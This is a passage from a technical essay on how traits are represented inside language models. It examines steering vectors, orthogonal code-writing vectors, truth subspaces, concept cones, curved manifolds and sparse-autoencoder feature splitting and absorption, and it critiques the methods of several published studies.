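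How surprising this is depends on how much v⊥ changed the vector. In the five-trait experiment v⊥ had length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 5, the altered vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, so the two should steer alike under almost any theory. Another version of the paper, with three traits, describes scaling v⊥ so that v + v⊥ is about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer, so this is possible only if v⊥ is small compared with v.

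Adding even a large v⊥ would leave all of v in place. The experiment therefore tests whether steering still works when v⊥ is added, not whether a separate direction can produce the same behaviour.

A small gap between two steered conditions should also be compared with the effect of steering itself. A d of 0.12 would be good evidence of equivalence if steering with v shifted the trait score by a d of 2, but not if the shift were only 0.2, because even an unrelated vector would then look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction, but a reliable shift can still be small.

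The results were weaker for the traits closest to honesty and care. In a further test on prompts like those used to extract the vectors, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, a fairly large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers that scored these traits. But greater variance would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

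They also measured directly how far the logits moved, this time using orthogonal vectors of the same length as v. In Qwen, steering with the formality vector moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them a further 40.9. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, adding the orthogonal vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Some of the movement may be harmless, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the orthogonal vectors clearly affected the later layers' output.

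Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion, because the logits under v and v + v⊥ were closer together than the logits under v and a random vector of the same length. However, replacing v with a random vector removes v as well as adding something new, whereas v + v⊥ keeps v. If the removal and the addition change the logits in roughly perpendicular directions, the distance for Qwen's formality vector should be √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9, and the measured distance was 57.8. The logits under v + v⊥ would therefore have been closer to those under v even if v⊥ were no different from any other random vector.

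Their explanation for the stable trait scores is that v consistently pushes the logits towards the trait, while v⊥ causes scattered changes that mostly cancel out. This is plausible, but if it is right, the vectors affect the output differently and happen to get similar scores for one trait. That is a weaker equivalence than the proposition describes.

In the last part of the study, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared differences in means with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and they treat this as further evidence that dissimilar vectors can steer the same trait. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a cosine of −0.54 could just as well be +0.54, which is about 24 times the typical value for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Some pairs therefore had a good deal in common, though none were close to identical.

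### Different methods, different vectors

Stronger evidence comes from studies that found different vectors without deliberately perturbing one. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but on average all seven types changed the behaviour as intended, and none was clearly better than the rest. On individual examples, however, steering often had the opposite effect.

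Random variation in the examples probably does not explain the differences between the vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) kept the type of prompt fixed and varied the number of examples. For most datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates these figures somewhat, but each type of prompt still seems to produce its own stable vector. A natural explanation is that each vector combines a part common to all the prompt types with a part specific to one type, which has little effect on the behaviour. Probes for deception also depend on their training prompts.

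Steering vectors that researchers train, rather than extract, can differ even when the training data are the same. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) hid a numerical function behind a meaningless codename and trained a steering vector, added only where the codename appeared, to make Gemma 3 12B predict the function's outputs from its inputs. With this vector, the model could also describe the function in words. Subtracting the average activation for the codename from the average activation for the function's real name gave another vector that worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed also gave vectors with low similarity to one another.

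One possible reason is that a vector can have a component in the null space, where it has no effect on the error. Gradient descent leaves this component unchanged, so if training starts from random values, the component will differ between runs. But the runs could also have found different ways of getting the same result, and cosine similarity alone does not distinguish the two explanations.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports a similar mismatch. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors from two sets of questions and from a pooled set had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. A vector from another set of questions aligned with none of them but still changed the model's behaviour on one of their sets. However, that vector came from layer 3, much earlier than the others. A layer can turn one direction into another, so a low cosine between vectors from different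 layers is weak evidence that they work differently.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

In a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 dimensions, a researcher found more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that made the model answer in computer code. Unlike v + v⊥, none of these contained any part of the vector the search started from.

The original vector came from an automatic search for directions that greatly change the model's activations. It had length 7, and adding it at layer 8 made the model reply to ordinary requests with Python. The researcher recorded the activations this caused at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt. Gradient descent then adjusted a new vector at layer 8 until it produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. After every step, the procedure removed any part of the new vector that lay along the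 original or any vector already found.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to fall to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python, even on prompts that the search had not used. Roughly the first 700 gave next-token probabilities very close to those under the original vector. Most vectors after about number 1,000 did not produce code.

The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working. The average of the first two new vectors only sometimes led to code, and the average of the first three led to other behaviour. With the average of the first 20, the model answered as it would have without steering.

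### Could one direction explain 800 vectors?

In the three-number example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) were orthogonal but had their effect through the same w. One participant in the online discussion of the code vectors suggested a similar explanation, that the vectors might all have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with one true direction for code. The participant argued that a space with so many dimensions would have room for a huge number of such vectors, but another showed that at most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, whatever the number of dimensions.

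The proof is short, and it can take the vectors' lengths into account. Suppose the model writes code whenever steering raises the activation's dot product with w by at least τ. Let n orthogonal vectors of length c all do this. Dividing each by c gives n perpendicular directions, and w has a value of at least τ/c along each one. The squares of a vector's values along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so

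n(τ/c)² ≤ ‖w‖², and therefore n ≤ (c‖w‖/τ)²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose the original vector pointed along w and was only just strong enough. The threshold τ would then be 7‖w‖, and with c = 20 the bound is (20/7)², or about 8 vectors. Even 8 is too generous in this case. The search kept every new vector orthogonal to the original, and a vector orthogonal to w has no effect on the dot product at all.

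For the bound to reach 800, the threshold has to be about ten times lower, at 0.71‖w‖ or less. The original vector would then have been far stronger than necessary, or poorly aligned with w. A random vector of length 20 in 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of 20/√2,048 = 0.44 along any given direction, so at least one random vector in 18 would exceed 0.71 and make the model write code. That seems unlikely, though it would be easy to check.

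This purely linear account also predicts that averages of the code vectors should produce code, but they did not. If every vector raises the dot product by at least τ, their average does too, because the dot product of an average is the average of the dot products.

A participant in the discussion pointed out that averaging also makes the vectors much shorter. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n:

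| Vectors in the average | Length of the average | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Code |
| 2 | 14.1 | Sometimes code |
| 3 | 11.5 | Not code |
| 20 | 4.5 | As without steering |

Single vectors had already stopped working at length 7, so it is not surprising that the average of 20, at length 4.5, failed. The averages of two and three were longer than 7, but they may also have been too short if single vectors start to lose their effect somewhere between 7 and 20. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they produced code again. So the code vectors can be combined if the total is long enough. This still does not fit a single linear direction, because the averages would then have worked without rescaling. It fits better with a broad region in which every sufficiently long vector has a similar effect, which resembles what other researchers call a concept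 cone.

Another participant noted that if the effect is first-order, one direction must be special. For any smooth measure of how much code the model writes, a small push increases it fastest along the gradient. But vectors of length 20 are not small pushes, and the gradient at one activation may not describe what happens that far away.

### Other explanations for the code vectors

The model may store several copies of a common feature such as code, each in a separate direction, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with the other active features. The researcher who found the vectors proposed this idea but doubted that a model would need 800 copies. If the idea is right, common features should have more orthogonal vectors than rare ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The search seemed to find fewer vectors for presumably rarer behaviours when the count was based on next-token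 probabilities, but reading the outputs suggested that there were about 800 for those too.

The fact that rescaled averages work also limits what the copies could be like. If each copy had its own threshold, a rescaled average of 20 vectors would push each one by only 4.5 units, when even 7 was too little. The copies would therefore have to combine their effects somewhere, but if those effects simply added up, the copies would amount to a single direction again.

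The vectors may instead be artefacts that push activations to places the model never reaches by itself. Their great length and their failure at length 7 support this. But the search did not penalise length, so it may have missed shorter vectors that work. The vectors also worked on prompts outside the search, which would be unexpected if they relied on a quirk of one prompt. Repeating the search with a penalty on length would help settle this. If it found only a handful of vectors, most of the 800 would probably be artefacts.

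A third account is that the eight layers from layer 8 to layer 16 are not linear, so they can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly identical outputs. A participant in the discussion tested this and found that different code vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The search had selected the code vectors for this property, so the test confirms that the search worked but does not explain why so many solutions exist.

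*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence of such convergence. The researchers trained one steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve mathematical reasoning, rewarding correct answers without rewarding similarity between the vectors. When they followed a vector's effect forward through the network, the resulting shift was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for much later layers. However, the vectors from all layers except the last changed the final activations in similar ways, and their average shifts there had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another.

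It's also possible that each vector merely makes the model start its reply with a different token typical of code, after which the most likely continuation is more code. Sinii and colleagues found a clear case of this mechanism. Their vector for the last layer mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. If the code vectors worked this way, the first tokens of the replies should differ from vector to vector. But the first 700 vectors gave nearly the same next-token probabilities on the prompt where the researcher measured them, which is some evidence against this explanation.

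Orthogonal vectors do not always work equally well. Sinii and colleagues trained three mutually orthogonal vectors at each of two middle layers, and at both layers each new vector gave lower accuracy than the one before. Their task was more demanding, because solving a mathematical problem takes many correct steps, while a crude intervention can make a model start writing code. They also trained the vectors to produce correct final answers rather than to reproduce a set of activations. The number of directions that can steer a behaviour may therefore depend on the behaviour and on how exact the result has to be.

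A trait such as honesty might have many steering vectors or few. Hundreds could produce a crude change in tone, while only a few might produce truthful answers across many subjects. Steering alone cannot show which of these vectors the model uses when it isn't being steered. For the code vectors, a researcher could test this by recording activations while the model writes code without steering. If the vectors reflect redundant features, activations along some of them should be unusually high. If the vectors are artefacts, those activations should be ordinary.

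## If a trait is not a line, what shape could it have?

A line is the simplest possible shape for a trait's representation. The code vectors in the previous section fitted a broad region better than a line, and researchers have proposed more general shapes, mainly flat subspaces, cones and curved manifolds.

### A flat subspace

A k-dimensional subspace contains every weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ of k directions, so a line is the case k = 1. It takes k numbers to describe an activation's position in the subspace.

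Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a two-dimensional subspace for the truth of factual statements. Truth is a property of statements rather than a trait, but a model that lies knowingly has to represent it. Earlier probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", had failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Bhopal is not in India". To find out why, Bürger and colleagues recorded LLaMA3-8B's activations for statements on six topics and fitted this formula:

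a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The two vectors t_G and t_P come from the fit.

For affirmative statements, going from false to true changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, the change is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction close to t_G + t_P. Between false and true negated statements, the dot product with t_G + t_P changes by

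2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

which is zero if the two vectors are equally long. In that case, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones.

The product τp is +1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 if it would be false. The negated sentence about Bhopal is false, so τp = (−1)(−1) = +1, which is correct because Bhopal is in India. The two dimensions therefore represent different facts about a sentence.

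Along t_G, true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, separated with an AUROC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so negation reversed the order of true and false. Five other models had a similar subspace, and adding German sentences or sentences with "and" and "or" did not reveal a third important dimension. Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions. When they removed both, true and false statements about cities were still separable, apparently along features specific to that topic.

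*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more than one dimension, using probes with separate directions for "true" and "false". The effective rank of the two directions, a measure of how many dimensions they span in practice, was 1.73 for one type of probe and 1.93 for another, out of a maximum of 2. If truth were a single axis, the directions would be exact opposites and their effective rank would be 1.

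A single direction can still work well when a trait occupies a subspace. For example, t_G alone separates true statements from false ones with few errors. But a researcher who uses a narrow set of examples will probably find a mixture of t_G and t_P instead.

### A concept cone

A concept cone contains the sums λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two orthogonal vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Every direction in a concept cone must have the same effect on behaviour, whereas a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it.

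In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones in models that answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They used gradient descent to find orthogonal vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, ablating it had to make the model answer "No" to true ones, and the model's output on unrelated text had to stay nearly the same. They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often ablating them switched a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched. In the one-dimensional case, the direction is a difference in means.

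| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

The three larger models seem to have a cone of at least five dimensions, while the effect weakens in the smaller ones.

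A single direction could still explain part of this. Suppose that only w, the direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, affects the answer. Every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least 1/√5 (about 0.45) with w, so strong enough steering along any of them would change the answer. Random directions drawn this way typically have a cosine of about 0.87 with w. Ablating one of them would remove roughly three quarters (0.87²) of the activation's value along w, which might be enough to switch the answer.

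The difference in means is evidence against this explanation. In Gemma 9B it switched every answer by itself, but its cosine with w is only about 0.10, judging from the cosines that Yu and colleagues report. Ablating it would leave about 99% of the value along w in place. At least two nearly orthogonal directions therefore seem to affect the answers.

It is less clear that these directions represent truth. A vector that makes the model answer "Yes" to any statement would also meet all three conditions. Yu and colleagues got similar results when the model answered "true" or "false", but answering "true" is also a way of agreeing. A better test would ask the model whether each statement is false, because a vector for truth and a vector for "Yes" would then push the answer in opposite directions.

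Cones may not exist for every concept. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment, and for toxicity they couldn't find even one valid direction to start from. They also note that finding several directions that work does not prove that a representation is non-linear.

### Can orthogonal directions affect each other?

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal involves several independent directions and multi-dimensional cones. The study needed a stricter test of independence than orthogonality, because changing an activation along one direction can change its value along an orthogonal direction in later layers.

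Steering along one direction can change an activation's value along another direction at right angles to it in at least two ways. First, a later layer can mix the two directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), and the next layer adds half of the first to the second, giving (a, b + a/2). Steering by 4 along the first axis then raises the value along the second by 2. Second, transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard length before they process it. If that length is 1, the activation (0, 3) becomes (0, 1). Adding 4 along the first axis gives (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the value along the second axis falls from 1 to 0.6.

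*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* calls two directions representationally independent if intervening on either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged throughout the network. This covers linear and non-linear effects, as well as effects that build up over many layers. Orthogonality still helps limit interference between features. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive an upper limit on this interference that depends on how much the features' directions overlap.

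*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested two directions for moral judgement in a different way, by steering with one at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapping them. Swapping made a difference of 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for random pairs of directions, and the paper treats this smaller difference as evidence that the two are independent. But about 8% of random pairs had a smaller difference still, so the result isn't unusual. Two identical directions would also pass the test, with a difference of zero, because swapping them changes nothing.

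### A curved manifold

Manifolds are the most general of these shapes, because they can be curved or flat. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

The formula has one term for each active concept. In each term, mᵢ is a position on the concept's manifold, and fᵢ converts that position into a vector in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line starting at the origin, each term is a multiple of a fixed direction and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use this model to study how sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features, break up curves. They do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

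The best-known example is the days of the week. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day n can sit on a circle at an angle of 360n/7 degrees. "Three days later" is then the same rotation from every day. On a line, it would mean three steps forward from Monday to Thursday, but four steps back from Saturday to Tuesday.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models can represent days of the week and months of the year as points on a circle. It also presents evidence that models use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, based on 49 questions about days and 144 about months. GPT-2 had the circles too but could not answer the questions, so a model can have a circular representation without being able to use it for this task. Each circle lies in a plane, so locating a day or month on it takes two directions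 instead of one.

The circle may be only seven separate points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took short excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. The surrounding text mostly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically rotate them into the gaps between days. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the positions in between.

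Lee and colleagues list two other well-known cases. In three language models, the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. Position along the spiral's axis can represent a number's size, and position around the axis can represent a repeating property, such as the last digit. In a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time, a token's position in the sequence is represented by distance from a centre, like the layers of an onion, so a direction alone cannot identify it.

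Days, months, numbers and positions are values that a model looks up or calculates with, not dispositions. These cases refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they are not evidence that any trait is curved.

### Linearity depends on what a layer has computed

A property can also look non-linear because the layer under study has not computed it in the form the researcher is looking for. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes distinguished "mine" from "yours" almost perfectly but did much worse with black and white. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece belongs to the player about to move when c and t match, so ownership is the product ct. If the network stores ownership, recovering the colour requires multiplying by t again, since (ct)t = c, and a linear probe can only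 take a weighted sum of ct and t.

Discretion, or sharing information only when allowed, has the same structure. Suppose a model represents whether it discloses something (d) and whether it has permission to (p). Suppose also that good conduct means disclosing exactly when it has permission.

| Conduct | d | p | dp | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares what it may share | +1 | +1 | +1 | Good |
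| Reveals a secret | +1 | −1 | −1 | Bad |
| Withholds what it may share | −1 | +1 | −1 | Bad |
| Keeps a secret | −1 | −1 | +1 | Good |

No line separates the good cases from the bad ones on the coordinates d and p. A linear rule would need a score ad + bp + k that is positive for the good cases and negative for the bad ones. The two good cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, and adding these gives k > 0. The two bad cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, and adding these gives k < 0, which contradicts k > 0.

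If a layer computes the product dp and stores it as a third coordinate, the direction (0, 0, 1) separates good conduct, which has the value +1 along it, from bad conduct, which has the value −1. The non-linear part of a transformer layer can compute such products, at least approximately. The same model could therefore represent discretion non-linearly at an early layer and linearly at a later one.

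Negation works the same way. Whether a sentence is true is the product of two factors, whether it would be true without "not" and whether it is affirmative or negated. A layer could represent both factors without representing their product. But at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where Bürger and colleagues took their measurements, the product was already available along t_G.

If a property becomes linear once the model has worked it out, more complicated judgements should need more layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. This fits the prediction, although the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

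Honesty may also depend on a match between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. If so, a failed probe for honesty at one layer would be weak evidence that honesty is represented as a curve, because a later layer might compute the match and store it along a single direction.

### Does unreliable steering show that traits are curved?

Much of the evidence about behaviour comes from steering that works on some prompts and fails on others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question had two possible answers, and steering made the intended one less likely on about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

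Each training question gives one difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Behaviours were easier to steer when the individual differences had a high cosine similarity with the steering vector, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along it.

The lengths of the vectors show how much the differences varied in direction. If all the differences have length L and their average cosine with the steering vector is c, the steering vector has length cL, because their components perpendicular to it cancel out. For the easiest behaviours, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, so the average cosine was about 0.5. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below about 0.25.

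Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction is a poor approximation to the behaviour, and suggests that such behaviours have non-linear representations. But the activation differences can also disagree when the representations are linear. Suppose the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half. Each difference is then t + sb, where t is the vector for the behaviour, b is the difference between the activations for "A" and "B", and s is +1 or −1. If b is orthogonal to t and four times as long, the cosine of each difference with t is 1/√17, or 0.24, which is as low as the cosines for the hardest behaviours in the thesis.

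This could also explain why steering sometimes backfires. If the examples are slightly unbalanced, some of b remains in the steering vector and pushes every answer towards "A", including on questions where "B" shows the behaviour. Braun cites earlier work that found such answer preferences even with balanced data and attributed part of steering's unreliability to them.

The thesis lists further possible causes:

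- The steering vector may also change other features.
- It may push activations to places the model never normally reaches.
- Different prompts may need different steering strengths, although the lengths of the differences were about equally variable for easy and hard behaviours.
- The right direction may change with the context.

Steering can also fail to increase a trait because the model already shows it, as happened often in the audit of 53 traits. Braun acknowledges that the two measurements correlate with successful steering but do not establish its cause.

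Braun found that activations for the hard behaviours overlapped along the steering vector but separated almost completely along directions found by two linear classifiers. This is weak evidence that the behaviours are linear, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Showing that the classifiers had found a direction for the behaviour would require testing them on new examples.

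### Steering along a curve

If a trait is curved, steering along the curve should work better than adding the same vector everywhere. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies models that generate images from text, gives a formula for this. An encoder e(x) estimates how far along a curve γ the activation x lies, and steering with strength α adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, moving from z to z + α adds αw, the usual constant vector. On the curve γ(z) = (z, z²), moving from z = 0 to z = 1 adds (1, 1), but moving from z = 1 to z = 2 adds (1, 3). Adding (1, 1) twice from (0, 0) would end at (2, 2) and miss the curve, which passes through (2, 4).

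*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and constant steering on eight traits in two small language models. The curved method in effect adds products and powers of an activation's numbers as extra coordinates, much like dp in the discretion example. It steers in a straight line in this larger space and converts the result back into an ordinary activation, which gives a curved path. The table's first four rows give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the trait. The last four give the rise in a judge's score out of 100.

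| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini: constant | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: constant | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
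| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

Curved steering did better than constant steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, did worse in 5, and tied in one. Its advantage was clearest for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where it appeared in both models. For corrigibility and rudeness, constant steering did better in Llama and curved steering did much better in Phi. If the difference reflects curvature, then a trait's curvature depends on the model.

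Some or all of the advantage might come from steering more strongly on the prompts that need it, rather than from curvature. Raval and colleagues found that their method changes both the direction and the length of the steering vector from one activation to another. A control that kept the direction fixed and varied only the length would separate the two effects.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and rebuild them. They then divided the shortest distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. They found ratios well above 1 and rejected the linear hypothesis. But a flat surface can also give a high ratio, because the ratio depends on the scale of the compressed coordinates as well as on curvature. If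 the autoencoder shrinks every distance to a third, a flat surface has a ratio of 3 everywhere.

A trait could also have several directions, each suited to a different context. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that one vector cannot suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input. When Raval and colleagues grouped corrigibility activations by similarity, the best steering vectors for the groups differed from the overall vector and formed clusters themselves. This result fits a few separate directions at least as well as it fits a smooth curve.

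## What happens to traits when activations are broken into learned features?

To extract a persona vector, a researcher first chooses a trait. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary activations, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. Honesty might appear as a single entry if it were a basic component of a model's activations, but the entries also depend on the size of the dictionary and even on the random values that training starts from.

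### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This makes the individual numbers in an activation hard to interpret, because each number contributes to many features.

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of values f, most of them zero, and its decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation:

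f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each value in f is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activation x̂. Researchers call a direction together with its value a latent. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents, often the sum of their values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values.

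If a network's features are directions and few are active at once, the way to rebuild an activation from the fewest parts should be to use those features. Researchers therefore hoped that SAEs would find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken into smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these features canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hoped to use such a list to check that a model will never lie.

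### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, an effect called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm, because a researcher who finds both latents can combine them.

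Absorption is harder to notice. Another latent in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with "s" but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a linear probe for "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that feature. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction before setting the latent to zero, so the model was using that part.

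The sparsity penalty explains this. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, with p the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Whenever c is active, p is active too. The table compares a dictionary that has a separate latent for each direction with one whose second latent points along p + c.

| Word | Activation | Separate latents: values (sum) | Absorbing latents: values (sum) |
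|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | p | 1 and 0 (1) | 1 and 0 (1) |
| "short" | p + c | 1 and 1 (2) | 0 and 1.41 (1.41) |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature was active alone in 20% of cases and together with its child in 5%. The average penalty is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with absorbing ones. The SAE learned the absorbing solution, although it had recovered all the features when they occurred independently. Absorption also appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

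*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for avoiding such ambiguity. An activation has only one description with at most m active entries if no set of 2m or fewer dictionary entries is linearly dependent. A dictionary that contains p, c and p + c fails this condition for m = 2 because these three entries are linearly dependent. The activation p + c can be described either by the single entry p + c or by p and c together.

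### A hypothetical honesty latent

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that is active whenever a reply is honest. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for admitting a mistake, admitting ignorance and correcting a user. If these together cover the same replies as the original latent, adding their values gives a measure of honesty.

With absorption, the larger dictionary would still have a general honesty latent, but the latent for admitting a mistake would take over its role in replies where the model admits one. A monitor that read only the general latent would then miss the honesty in those replies. Setting the general latent to zero would leave this kind of honesty in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model handles it separately.

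A large dictionary can also combine features that the network stores separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so its sparsity penalty is lower. An SAE might likewise learn nine latents for three forms of honesty in each of medicine, law and finance, even if the network had no separate feature for admitting legal mistakes.

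### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

When adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises instead, it is usually because the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE and used the others to replace their counterparts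 there. On average, both steps improved the reconstruction.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed something, rather than describing it more coarsely. So the lack of an honesty latent in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent honesty.

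### Taking latents apart

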